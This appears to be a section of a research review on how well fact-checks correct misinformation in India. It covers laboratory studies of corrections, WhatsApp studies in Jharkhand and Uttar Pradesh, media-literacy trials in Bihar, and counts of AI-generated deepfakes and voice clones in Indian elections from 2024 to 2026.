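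The figure is larger for science misinformation. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) reanalysed Chan and Albarracín's data and separated two effects they had combined. He estimated the remaining influence of the falsehoods at 0.39 and the effect of correction at 0.48, but warned readers not to cite either number because the studies are too different for their average to mean much.

Possible publication bias is another reason to doubt the larger figure. In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin noted that experiments that found little remaining influence seem to be missing from the literature, as do experiments with weak corrections. The remaining influence is probably real, but small for a typical falsehood corrected soon after people read it.

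### What makes a correction stronger

The most useful thing to add to a correction is an explanation that replaces the false one. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, and *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis of 65 studies, found a strong effect for corrections that appealed to coherence. For an Indian fact-checker, this means explaining what a video really shows as well as saying that its caption is false. The Uttar Pradesh correction to the abduction rumour did this by giving a love marriage as the reason the woman had left with the man.

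Who delivers the correction also matters. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked best when they came from the source of the falsehood, which fact-checkers can seldom arrange. In a more recent experiment, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest.

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders of a correction significantly extended its effect. Fact-checkers who see the same rumour return every few months would do well to resend the old fact-check, even to people who have already read it.

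The order of the parts of a correction matters much less than fact-checkers have often supposed. Some researchers used to advise against repeating a myth, or at least against opening with it, because they feared this would make it familiar. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on subjects including climate change, vaccines and hypnotism. All four compared corrections that opened with the myth to ones that opened with the fact, and three also tested corrections that gave only the fact.

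The differences were mostly small or absent. In one exception, the correction said that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming. People who read the myth first estimated the figure at 77%, and people who read the fact first estimated it at 89%. That result came from a single question, which may not be very reliable. Swire-Thompson and colleagues advise fact-checkers to worry less about format and more about getting corrections to the people likely to hold the false belief. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reached a similar result for a popular format that states the fact, then the myth, then the fact again. In two experiments with 1,046 people, this format worked well, but no better than an ordinary correction that stated the myth first.

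### Belief echoes

The warehouse experiments test how people explain an event, but a person falsely accused of something is likely to care more about reputation. Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping attitudes after a correction had successfully discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. She calls these lingering effects belief echoes. According to Mickelberg and colleagues' summary, one false allegation was that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. People who read it and then a correction still rated the candidate lower than people who had never read it, but only when the candidate belonged to the opposing party.

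Thorson's earlier doctoral dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013), distinguishes two ways a corrected falsehood can keep its influence. In an affective echo, the accusation leaves a bad feeling that the correction is too weak to cancel, and the person is largely unaware of this. Affective echoes appeared across party lines. In a cognitive echo, the person knows the accusation is false but reasons that other bad things about the candidate are now more likely to be true. Cognitive echoes were more common when the accusation fitted what the person already thought.

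Thorson points out that belief echoes give politicians a strong incentive to spread falsehoods, since some of the damage remains after a falsehood is exposed. She also found a deterrent, because politicians who made false claims suffered for it themselves. But that deterrent depends on voters knowing who made the claim, which they often don't in a WhatsApp group that hides its party connections.

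Later tests have had mixed results. The dog-kicking claim still made people like John slightly less after it was retracted. Mickelberg and colleagues' other two experiments used claims about an affair with a friend's wife and the felling of a neighbour's tree, and found no remaining damage from either. Combining all three experiments gave no clear answer. The researchers suggest that the true effect may be very small, so studies of ordinary size find it only sometimes. The effect may also require an existing reason to dislike the person. John had no party, religion or caste, whereas Thorson's candidates had a party that some participants already disliked.

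Negative falsehoods may also be harder to undo than positive ones. van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, asked Dutch participants to rate a fictional German hospital before and after reading a news article. The article said that the hospital had either the highest Covid-19 recovery rate or the highest death rate in Western Europe, and half the participants then read a correction. In the first of two studies, participants who read the corrected bad news rated the hospital about half a point lower than they had before reading the article, on a scale from -5 to 5. Ratings fell by about the same amount among those who read the corrected good news, though they might have been expected to return to their original rating.

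van Huijstee and colleagues read this as evidence that negative claims persist, and the second study repeated the pattern. But it is also consistent with a vaguer kind of damage, in which people think less of any institution caught up in a false story. Ratings may also simply have drifted down the second time people gave them, and the first study had no group that read nothing to rule this out. Nor did the correction change beliefs much. On average, people who read it were still close to undecided about whether the article was true. The study is therefore weak evidence that attitudes stay damaged after the factual belief has been put right.

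### How both views can be true

Much of the disagreement with Porter and Wood comes from the choice of comparison. They stress how much better corrected people do than uncorrected people, while proponents of this view stress that corrected people still do worse than those who never saw the falsehood. Simmons gives the example of a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five, so the diet worked but left five pounds to lose.

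But the comparison does not explain everything. The American election experiments also had a group that saw neither the falsehood nor the fact-check. People who saw both were about six points more accurate than that group, whereas on the continued influence view they should have been less accurate.

The difference probably lies in what the unexposed group already believed. People who never read about the paint in the invented warehouse hardly mention it, so a correction can hardly reduce mentions below that level. Real political claims, however, are already in circulation. Coppock and colleagues found that even in the group shown nothing, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe each false claim that favoured Republicans. Some of these people had presumably come across the claims before, so the fact-check could correct beliefs that the experiment had not created.

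The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Porter and Wood mostly ask people whether a claim is true, while researchers in the warehouse experiments ask people to explain something else and check whether the claim appears in their answers. A voter may correctly say that a minister did not take a bribe, but an hour later blame the minister's corruption when asked why a bridge is unfinished.

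### From invented fires to political messages

Falsehoods in fictional stories are easier to correct than real ones. People have no stake in a story about a warehouse, and in the laboratory they usually see the falsehood once and the correction a few minutes later. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a much larger effect on falsehoods that researchers had constructed (a correlation of 0.48) than on real falsehoods (0.14) or political ones (0.15).

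Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when people had seen the falsehood several times, when they attributed it to a credible source, when the correction came later, and when it clashed with their worldview. A political rumour in a family WhatsApp group can meet all four conditions. It may arrive from three relatives before a fact-checker has seen it. For such rumours, the small average influence that remained after correction in the laboratory studies is probably an underestimate.

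Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem in other ways. The paint matters so much in the warehouse story because everything else depends on it. A rumour that explains a real death or riot works in the same way, and its correction should include the true cause. But many political messages, such as false quotations and invented endorsements, do not explain anything. They can be removed without leaving a gap, so the mental-model explanation gives little reason to expect their influence to persist.

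How well people know the target probably matters too. In the American election study, which Thorson helped to run, the false claims did almost no damage to politicians' standing, so there was little harm that could outlast a correction. A local candidate, a journalist or a private citizen is more vulnerable, because the accusation may be most of what people know about them.

None of these experiments took place in India, and most used written text with American, Australian or Dutch participants. Indian rumours often arrive as voice notes and video. Researchers have begun to use similar designs with deepfakes, but corrected videos may not keep the same influence as corrected text. Literacy may matter as well. In the eye-movement study, weaker readers benefited less from corrections than stronger readers, even though all of them were university students. The Uttar Pradesh experiment avoided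 this problem by using audio. Because everyone in it heard the rumours, it can show that a correction reduced support for the attackers, but not how much of that support the rumours had created or how much of their effect remained.

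## The view that volume and group loyalty defeat fact-checks in private chats

A third group of researchers, many of whom study India, argue that false messages on WhatsApp far outnumber fact-checks, and that few fact-checks reach the chats where the falsehoods circulate. Those that do must persuade people who believe the falsehood partly because it fits their religion or party, or because a relative sent it. If they are right, it matters little whether a correction repeats the myth or supplies a better explanation.

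Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024) take this view furthest in *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, writing that fact-checking appeared to be "an exercise in futility" in the village chats they studied. The evidence about volume concerns whether fact-checks reach people, while the evidence about loyalty mostly concerns whether people believe them.

### The government unit's record

The Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit is a useful test of capacity because it publishes how many requests it receives and how many checks it produces. People can send it claims through a WhatsApp hotline or a website, according to *PIB Fact Check Unit* (2025), the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's written reply to a question in parliament.

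PIB Fact Check received 252,795 queries between 2 April 2020 and 31 December 2025. Of these, 71,705 were what it calls actionable, meaning they concerned the central government. It published 2,787 checks from 19 December 2019 to the end of 2025, or about one for every 26 actionable queries. Its output rose from 285 checks in 2021 to 611 in 2025, which is still fewer than two a day.

One check can answer many queries, so these figures do not mean that 25 of every 26 queries went unanswered. Suppose that 100 queries arrive in a week, 60 about the same forged notice and 40 each about a different claim. One check would answer the first 60, but the unit would need 40 more to answer the rest. The published totals do not show how many queries concerned the same claim, so outsiders cannot work out what share received an answer. Storyboard18's *Press Information Bureau flags 1,575 fake news cases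 since 2022* (2025) reports that the unit also takes up claims on its own initiative, so some checks may not answer any query.

The ratio has since fallen a little, to about 21 queries per check. PIB Fact Check recorded 7,554 actionable queries and 367 checks in the first seven months of 2026.

The PIB Fact Check Unit's narrow remit is probably a bigger problem than its speed. The unit classed 181,090 queries, about 72% of the total, as outside its remit. Someone who asks about a miracle cure or a kidnapping in the next district will normally have to find an independent fact-checker. Someone who does get a verdict may be the only member of the chat to see it. The unit publishes its checks, including checks of deepfakes and other AI-generated videos, on its official social media accounts, according to IANS's *PIB Fact Check Unit publishes 2,913 fact checks dispelling fake narratives*.

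Queries also cover only a small part of what circulates. The unit received about 120 a day. India has around 500 million WhatsApp users, so over nearly six years that is roughly one query for every 2,000 users. To send one, a person has to doubt a message, know that the hotline exists and bother to write. People who believe a rumour have little reason to ask about it, so the unit may never receive a query about a falsehood that everyone in a group accepts.

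Fact-checkers struggle with volume even on open platforms. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024), a study of an American election campaign, found that they had checked fewer than half of the prominent false narratives. The median check came four days after the narrative appeared, and by then most images in public WhatsApp groups would have stopped circulating. Checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about these narratives, and people nearly always shared the checks with their own political side.

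*Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (2021), a survey about Covid-19 rumours, gives a more hopeful estimate of how many people fact-checks reach. On average, fewer than half of the people who had seen a rumour had also seen a fact-check of it. For the most widespread rumour, about drugs, 48.6% of all participants had seen a fact-check. But these were among the best-known rumours in the world, and they spread when people were paying unusual attention to official health advice. A fact-check of a rumour known only in one part of Bihar is unlikely to reach as large a share of the people who saw the rumour.

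### Viral messages in one village

Garimella and colleagues examined what reached ordinary users' phones in a village of about 9,000 people in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India with a history of mob violence. One of the researchers, an experienced fact-checker from the village, recruited acquaintances in its public meeting places. The volunteers scanned a code that gave the researchers' software access to their WhatsApp accounts, then chose which groups to donate. The software left out groups with fewer than six members, removed names and phone numbers, and blurred faces in images.

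Thirty-one men donated 53,389 messages from 164 groups, all sent in the summer of 2023. WhatsApp had labelled 604 of them "forwarded many times". The fact-checker classified all 604, reading the messages posted before and after each one to see how the group responded. More than half of the 604 were videos, compared with 3% of all messages.

Garimella and colleagues classified 158 of the 604 items, or 26%, as misinformation. Liu and colleagues found a somewhat lower share, one in five, among highly forwarded messages in Uttar Pradesh. About 19% of the items in Garimella and colleagues' sample promoted the BJP and 14% attacked Congress, the main national opposition party, while only 0.5% attacked the BJP. A fifth expressed hatred of Muslims, and a similar share told Hindus that their religion or rights were under threat. Some items belonged to several of these categories. Of the misinformation,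 44% was designed to stir up hatred of Muslims.

Most of the men had no direct connection to the BJP, so this material reached people outside the party's network of groups. Much of it came through groups organised by caste, which accounted for about 8% of all messages but 45% of the viral ones. Garimella and colleagues attribute this to members' trust in one another.

Fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 false items, including some health claims they had debunked every year since 2017. The other 98 were still circulating without a fact-check, which suggests that the gap in coverage was bigger than the government unit's figures alone indicate. Group members only occasionally shared links to existing fact-checks. None of the 604 viral items was a fact-check, and a group member corrected the falsehood in only one of the 158 cases.

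The village-wide groups also contained no substantial challenge to the falsehoods, even though their members came from several castes and religions, including communities that the messages attacked. People's reluctance to contradict a neighbour or an elder in public may therefore matter as much as agreement with the message.

Debunked items may keep circulating because people never see the fact-check, or because they see it and forward the item anyway. Garimella and colleagues favour the first explanation, which fits the near-absence of fact-checks from the groups. It also fits *Fact-checks are for the Top 0.1%* (Seelam, Paul Choudhury and colleagues, 2024), which describes how hard Indian fact-checkers find it to reach rural people and make them aware that fact-checks exist. But the donated messages cannot show how the men would have reacted to a fact-check.

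The data may also make fact-checks look less useful than they are. They include the false videos that people forwarded, but not the ones that people decided not to forward after reading a fact-check. They also leave out corrections made in person, such as a nephew telling his uncle that a video is fake.

The sample is small and unusual. The volunteers were mostly unemployed Hindu men in their twenties who knew the researcher. No women or Muslims took part, though Muslims make up about 30% of the village. A Muslim sample might have shown a very different political slant. One person alone judged which items were propaganda or hatred. The far larger Uttar Pradesh study gives some reassurance about the share of false content, but the finding that almost nobody corrected it comes only from this one village.

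### One hour of training in the 2019 election

Loyal party supporters may not welcome a fact-check even when it reaches them. Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested whether training people to check stories themselves would overcome this. The experiment involved 1,224 people in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India, during the May 2019 general election.

Interviewers visited about two-thirds of the participants at home and spent an hour teaching them to recognise false stories. According to a summary by Nagawa for the American Political Science Association, the training covered reverse image searches, which find earlier uses of a picture, and how to use a fact-checking website. They also received a flyer with tips and corrections of four false political stories. Some got corrections of stories that favoured the BJP, and the others got corrections of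 stories that hurt it. The remaining third formed a comparison group.

Two weeks later, after people had voted but before the results were out, the interviewers returned, showed them 14 news stories, 12 of them false, and asked them whether each was false. People who had received the training did no better on average than those who had not.

The average hid a difference between BJP supporters and other participants. Trained non-supporters spotted 0.28 more false stories that favoured the BJP than untrained non-supporters. Trained BJP supporters spotted 0.14 fewer of these stories than untrained supporters. Without training, BJP supporters were better than others at spotting false stories, so the training removed some of their advantage. Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning. Supporters did not get worse at spotting false stories that hurt the BJP.

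This is one of the few experiments to find something like the backfire effect, so proponents of the loyalty argument give it weight. But the effect is small, as if about one in seven trained supporters missed one more story. It also appeared in one subgroup and for one kind of story, during an election. Some supporters may have called a flattering story true to show loyalty to the party without believing it. Badrinathan calls for more work on whether the result is robust.

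The test left little room for improvement, since participants identified 9.91 of the 12 false stories on average. Half of those stories were each believed by fewer than 10% of the sample. Because the main measure counted only false stories, a person who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. Badrinathan reports that the results held when she included the two true stories, but two stories are too few to change the measure much.

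The experiment also gives some support to the view that corrections work. Immediately after the training, interviewers asked about two false stories they had just corrected, and fewer than 5% of participants still thought either was true, although many may have doubted the stories already. But participants did not apply the lesson to other stories two weeks later. The study is therefore clearer evidence against short training than against fact-checks of particular claims. In the later vigilantism experiment, direct corrections worked even on the most distrustful participants.

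### Corrections backed by Hindu scripture

Religion may matter more than party, and it has divided Indian politics for much longer. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, surveyed 1,600 Hindu internet users in 2021, after India's second wave of Covid-19. They measured religiosity with eight questions about daily practice, such as how often people prayed or fasted and whether they would consult an astrologer before fixing a wedding date. Participants then judged 12 headlines about Covid-19, some true and some false.

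Participants judged an average of 6.02 headlines correctly, no better than chance. More than half believed each false headline, and over three-quarters believed that the virus was a Chinese biological weapon. The least religious participants judged about nine headlines correctly and the most religious about four and a half. This relationship held after accounting for party support. It does not prove that religion causes people to believe falsehoods, since religious people may belong to groups where more falsehoods circulate.

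Chauchard and Badrinathan's interviews show how religion and group membership can together lead people to believe and share messages. One woman said she believed a medical falsehood from a WhatsApp group because her religion taught that the remedy was right, and because passing it on to her children was part of being Hindu. Another person said they forwarded messages they were unsure about to a Hindu group to avoid being the only member who shared nothing, and took a message to be true if many people liked it.

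The researchers then tested whether appeals to religious loyalty could counter misinformation. They showed participants screenshots of invented WhatsApp chats in which one user posted a falsehood and another corrected it. In the standard version, the second user said only that the claim was wrong. In the religious version, the second user posted a verse about the importance of truth or against slander from the Bhagavad Gita or the Mahabharata, two ancient Hindu texts. Two further versions added a plea to verify messages before posting and showed a group name, either Hindu or BJP. A comparison group read a chat about a harmless subject such as sport. Each participant saw one chat about a conspiracy theory and one about a false medical claim.

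Scripture worked better against conspiracy theories than a plain correction, though the correction also helped. People who saw the verse alone were about 16% less vulnerable to false claims than the comparison group. The religious versions also improved judgements of headlines that nobody in the chat had corrected, whereas the plain correction helped only with the claim it addressed.

The scripture alone had no detectable effect on belief in medical falsehoods. Versions that also named the group reduced belief relative to the comparison group, but not significantly more than the plain correction did. Chauchard and Badrinathan suggest that faith in traditional remedies is older and more deeply rooted than a rumour about the origin of a virus. People may also fear disapproval from relatives if they reject such remedies.

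The most important result for the argument about loyalty, reported in a footnote, is that none of the religious corrections did better than the plain one when the conspiracy theory concerned Muslims. Their advantage came from claims that did not target Muslims. Scripture therefore added the least on the subject where group hostility is strongest, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

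These results suggest that wording matters, since a correction in terms that people already respect can do more than a bare denial, at least for some claims. The religious corrections worked about equally well across the sample, so devout people were no harder to correct than others. The researchers had expected these corrections to work better on the most religious participants.

The experiment did not address the problem of reach, since every participant read the correction. Participants also watched a stranger being corrected, which is easier to accept than being corrected in front of relatives. They answered questions straight after the chats, and Chauchard and Badrinathan say their aim was to change what people were willing to endorse, which may differ from what people privately believe. But changing what people endorse in a group chat could still reduce the number of falsehoods that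 other members see.

### Four months of lessons

The main reply to the loyalty argument is that an hour may have been too short. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a much longer programme in Bihar with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. The researchers worked with Jeevika, a state government agency, which offered the programme as an official course with a certificate. They randomly chose about half of the villages for lessons on misinformation. Students in the other villages had the same number of lessons in conversational English, so both groups spent time with teachers and classmates.

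Between November 2023 and March 2024, the students attended four 90-minute sessions in community libraries, with homework in between. The first session explained what misinformation is and how it causes harm. Later sessions covered the biases that lead people to accept claims they like, and taught students how to judge a source, search for an image and decide whether to share a message. In the last session, students acted out a family dinner at which a parent shares a false health claim and a child has to respond. The examples were about health, and the course deliberately avoided party politics.

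A few weeks later, interviewers asked the students to rate four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Students in the villages where the course was taught were better at telling true from false by 0.32 standard deviations, about three times the gain of 0.11 that Amar and colleagues cite from an earlier Indian study of short written tips. The 0.32 figure includes students who skipped classes, so the effect on those who attended was larger. Belief fell for all four false claims, most of all for the claim that cow urine cures Covid-19. Students also became slightly more doubtful of the true claims.

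The researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 students about four months after the course. Those who had taken it were still better at judging health claims, by 0.26 standard deviations, and their extra doubt about true claims was no longer detectable. India had held a general election in the meantime, so the interviewers also asked about political stories that had gone viral during the campaign. The course had covered none of these stories, but its students judged them better by 0.31 standard deviations. Nearly all of that gain came from rejecting false stories.

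One parent or guardian of each student also answered questions, and those whose children had taken the course scored 0.27 standard deviations higher at judging health claims. In Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an interview about the trial, one of the researchers credited the lasting effect to using hands-on activities and role-play instead of memorising facts.

The trial is strong evidence that people in one of India's poorest states can learn to reject false claims, including political ones, and still do so months later. It is weaker evidence about party loyalty. The researchers were working with the government, so they could not ask students which party they supported. Instead, they estimated each household's politics by asking 1,664 prominent villagers how different castes had voted. They found no consistent difference between BJP households and others,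 but an estimate this rough could easily hide one. Teenagers may also be less attached to a party than the adults Badrinathan trained in 2019. The parents' gains were reliable only for health claims, so the trial did not show that the lessons changed how adults judge political stories.

The course may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Specially recruited teachers ran it, families trusted Jeevika, and all the students had volunteered. Amar and colleagues warn against assuming that ordinary schools would get the same results. They put the full cost at $4.84 per student, which would fall below $1 if existing teachers gave the lessons and start-up costs were excluded.

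Only 11.5% of the students owned a phone and 19% used the internet, so most had little experience of the group chats where the falsehoods circulate. The trial measured how they judged stories in an interview, and did not track what they later did on WhatsApp. Students who had taken the course were more likely to say they would not pass on a friend's false story, but they were no more willing to correct the friend, which was the step missing from the Jharkhand groups.

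## How much of India's false content is made with AI

Nearly all the falsehoods in the studies so far were rumours, headlines and stories that could be made without AI. How well those results apply to India now depends partly on how much of its false content is AI-made. In 2024 the share was small in both WhatsApp messages and published fact-checks. In 2025 AI-made content accounted for a fifth of the fact-checks published by the Indian outlet BOOM. The WhatsApp counts date from 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear whether private chats have changed as much. These figures cover only the supply of false content, not the effect of fact-checks on belief, sharing or reputation.

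### The 2024 general election

The most direct evidence on private chats comes from Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) reports that Garimella and Chauchard's sample covered 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh and 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. Of those messages, 1%, or fewer than two dozen, contained AI-generated content. The count left out text and audio, so it would have missed a cloned voice sent as a voice note.

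*Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella's draft paper on an earlier stage of the work, examined more than 2,000 items from the phones of about 400 people that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times between August and October 2023. He found fewer than a dozen made with AI. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a futuristic railway station that people passed off as the new one in Ayodhya. In one video, software matched a muscular Hindu monk's lips to hateful remarks about Muslims. Others were memes, erotic clips and inspirational messages.

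Garimella also looked for AI-written text and detected none, but he could not tell whether Hindi text generators were still too poor to be useful or their output was too hard to recognise. The 400 people were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the messages came from months before the campaign. But he gave a similar figure while voting was under way, saying in Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024) that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated.

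Fact-checkers also found little AI-generated content during the election. Project Shakti, a Google-funded collaboration of fact-checkers and about 50 newsrooms, produced more than 6,600 fact-checks in three months. Its coordinator, Syed Nazakat, said in an interview with Nyariki that 2% of the content they checked was AI-generated, far less than the group had expected, while 86% was images or videos. In *2024 Elections Report*, Jacob (2024) counted 12 AI-made items among the 258 election claims that BOOM checked from March to May, or 4.7%. Nine were voice clones and three were deepfakes. Logically Facts (2024), another fact-checking organisation, found eight among 224, or just under 4%.

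The WhatsApp figure and the fact-checkers' figures are closer than they look. The 1% is a share of all viral messages, most of which are harmless, whereas the fact-checkers' figures are shares of the claims they investigated. In the larger Uttar Pradesh sample that Liu and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of viral items were misinformation. If the same proportion of Garimella and Chauchard's 1,858 messages was misinformation, about 370 were false. Even if all the AI-made items were false, they would make up only about 5% of those 370, which is close to BOOM's share.

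Old and mislabelled footage was far more common than AI-made content. Of BOOM's 258 checks, 111 concerned old or unrelated pictures and videos that people presented as new, and 53 concerned cropped or doctored material. Logically Facts found 97 cases of old or unrelated footage and 72 of edited or fabricated posts. Its fact-checkers most often had to trace real videos to their source, and seldom had to decide whether a video was real.

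### Why there were so few deepfakes

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur whose department built a detection tool, prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes during the election, but his team processed 800 to 1,000 in three months. Vatsa told BOOM that most deepfake research had focused on English, and that good fakes in Hindi or regional languages needed money and specialised teams. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) gave a similar explanation, citing the limits of available tools and the cost of sophisticated fakes.

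Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) put more weight on social pressures in *Generative Propaganda*. In June 2024 they interviewed 37 people in India, including fact-checkers, journalists, political consultants and influencers. Many who made political content feared arrest or defamation suits, or worried that clients would drop them if a deception was exposed. One studio founder stopped making deepfakes for a time after a fake video of an actress became a national scandal, and later put visible watermarks on his work.

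Campaigns had less reason to deceive than outsiders assumed. A consultant told Daepp and colleagues that he had made a picture of a candidate look like a cartoon so that supporters would take in the message without believing the picture was real. Campaigns also commissioned AI songs, dubbed speeches and holiday greetings in a candidate's voice. In the two months before the election, voters received more than 50 million AI-generated calls using the cloned voices of political leaders, according to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* (2026). These calls are evidence that campaigns used AI heavily, but most were authorised campaign messages, which do not belong in a count of fakes.

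If cost and language held deepfakes back, their number should rise as tools improve, whereas if fear of the law did, the rise should come mainly from people whom Indian law cannot easily reach, such as anonymous accounts and operators abroad. Gupta and Mathews report that politicians did ask for deceptive material. One AI specialist received requests for faked recordings of opponents' gaffes and for fake videos of the clients' own candidates, which could be used to discredit any real footage that emerged. He refused, but cheap, easy tools would let politicians make such material themselves.

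### Two clips from the campaign

Two of the campaign's best-known fakes were videos that spread in April 2024, in which the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Prime Minister Modi and endorse Congress. Their makers had added AI-cloned voices to the footage. BOOM and Logically Facts both investigated the videos and included them in their AI totals. The actors filed complaints, but in late September, more than three months after the election results, Gupta and Mathews could find no official update on either case.

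Voice cloning suited this kind of false content because it was cheap and could be paired with existing footage. Shortly before Delhi voted, two fake news bulletins used the cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to report that a candidate of the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) was ahead in the polls. A third clip was presented as a phone call in which an AAP politician, Swati Maliwal, described an assault to a YouTuber. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), reports from the Deepfakes Analysis Unit led the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs to ban a series of people who had made misleading audio with its software.

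The clip of the home minister, Amit Shah, was made without AI. It appeared to show him promising to end reservations, the quotas in education and public jobs, for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, groups that have historically faced discrimination. Hundreds of social media users shared it during the campaign. BOOM traced the footage to the 2023 state election in Telangana, where Shah had promised to scrap reservations for Muslims. Someone had cut the speech so that the promise seemed to apply to the other groups.

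Context describes a brief furore before fact-checkers declared the video a fake made with basic editing. Logically Facts recorded that the BJP and several mainstream news organisations nevertheless called it a deepfake. The mistake gave the public an exaggerated idea of how much AI was used in the campaign, and a count of deepfakes based on news reports would have included the clip. Pratik Sinha of Alt News told Context that platforms had put money into debunking deepfakes when they should have studied the market better, since viewers were more likely to believe a real clip with a false label than an AI-generated video of a dead leader.

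Nobody measured how many WhatsApp users received either fake, or how many of them later saw a fact-check. The complaints and fact-checks show how institutions responded, but it is unknown whether voters changed their minds about Modi or Shah.

### BOOM's count doubles

BOOM publishes the longest consistent series on AI-made falsehoods in India. It recorded 97 AI-related fact-checks in 2023 and 108 in 2024, when they made up 8.35% of the 1,291 checks it published, according to its own analysis. In 2025 it recorded 219 out of 1,067, or 20.5% (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*).

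The share rose faster than the number because BOOM published fewer checks overall. AI-related checks went up by 111 while all others fell by 335. The 2025 AI-related checks would have made up 17% of the 2024 total, still double the 2024 share, so AI did become a larger part of BOOM's work.

In 2024, BOOM's AI cases consisted of 41 voice clones, 39 images and 28 deepfake videos and audio clips. The largest group, 14 cases, involved fake investment schemes, often with the cloned voice of a business leader or minister. Twelve more promoted bogus health products and 12 concerned the general election, so more of the AI cases already involved fraud than the election. The 12 election cases made up about 4% of the 307 election-related checks BOOM published that year.

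Alt News (2026) reported a steeper rise from a much lower base. It checked 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025, compared with seven in 2024. It does not give its total output for either year, so the AI share of its fact-checks is unknown. In ten of the 39 cases, political parties, politicians or news media had presented the item as real. Several national outlets ran a video with AI-generated audio in which the sister of Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan appeared to accuse the country's army chief of engineering conflict with India. Two broadcasters reported an AI clip of a lioness sniffing a sleeping man as a real event, although the YouTube channel it came from had said it was digitally made.

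The increase in both series is probably real, since both organisations found more AI in the same year and the tools were improving quickly. The counts also depend heavily on what each organisation considers worth checking. Alt News says it took up only seven cases in 2024 because few others seemed important enough in the Indian context. BOOM, which covered more scams and celebrity fakes, found 108.

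### AI slop and the conflict with Pakistan

BOOM divided the AI material of 2025 into two kinds. It classed 78 of the 219 checks as AI slop. Eleven concerned the Maha Kumbh, a vast Hindu pilgrimage held early in the year. These included checks of pictures that placed Elon Musk, Lionel Messi and the head of Google among the pilgrims, and of a video of an enormous snake supposedly seen there. Another 14 covered content showing animal attacks, natural disasters or unlikely friendships between people and wild animals.

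Slop can still deceive and alarm people. In November 2025, a clip that looked like security footage showed a tiger dragging a man away, supposedly in a specific town in Maharashtra. Users sent it to Alt News's WhatsApp helpline to ask if it was real, one of the few direct signs that such material reached people on private chats. Tiger warnings also spread much like warnings about kidnappers, because people forward both to protect their neighbours.

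The other kind was political and military. BOOM made 45 checks of deepfakes that targeted prominent Indians, many of them after May 2025, when India launched military strikes against Pakistan in response to a terrorist attack in Pahalgam, Kashmir. Twenty-two of these checks concerned military leaders. In some fakes, the chief of defence staff and the head of the navy appeared to make damaging admissions about the fighting. Others showed Modi, Shah and the foreign minister apologising to Pakistan, or well-known news anchors reporting against their own government.

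Chowdhury calls this a sustained and coordinated campaign. The evidence for coordination is the similarity of the targets and an earlier BOOM investigation of accounts on X, and it doesn't include an admission or a court finding. The fakes fit Daepp and colleagues' argument about legal risk, because an anonymous account spreading a false confession by an admiral faces much less of it than an Indian campaign consultant. During a war, viewers also have few ways to check a general's supposed words against what they can observe.

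The two categories together account for 123 of the 219 checks. BOOM's description of two parallel trends leaves out the other 96, or 44%. Chowdhury mentions one example elsewhere in the report, an AI-generated video of a young man begging for his life, which people shared as footage of a Hindu victim in Bangladesh.

### Bihar and the state elections of 2026

BOOM published 77 fact-checks about the Bihar state election in late 2025, the first large vote after the rise in AI cases. Nine of them, about 12%, concerned deepfakes of political leaders, including the state's chief minister, Nitish Kumar. That is roughly two and a half times the AI share of BOOM's checks in the 2024 general election. The full AI share in Bihar may have been somewhat higher, because the nine cover only leaders and BOOM also debunked an AI-edited endorsement by the actor Manoj Bajpayee. False stories about stolen votes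 were more common, with 16 checks.

Outlook India misread these figures when it wrote that the Bihar election accounted for 77 fact-checks of deepfakes and AI-generated political content. The 77 are all of BOOM's Bihar checks, whatever the technique, and most covered other kinds of falsehood. Outlook India's figure is about eight times the count of leader deepfakes and wrongly suggests that AI dominated the election's false content.

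Five more elections followed in April 2026, in Assam, West Bengal, Tamil Nadu, Kerala and Puducherry. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) reviews the falsehoods BOOM found in each place. In West Bengal, they included an AI image, made to look like security footage, of a former BJP member of parliament at a rival party's office. In Kerala and Assam, people shared AI pictures of Modi surrounded by camera crews to suggest that he had staged his campaign visits. Other falsehoods did not involve AI, such as footage of security forces in Bangladesh that people presented as West Bengal. Rizwan says AI content was deployed at scale but does not give its share of BOOM's checks, and BOOM had not published a figure for 2026 by June.

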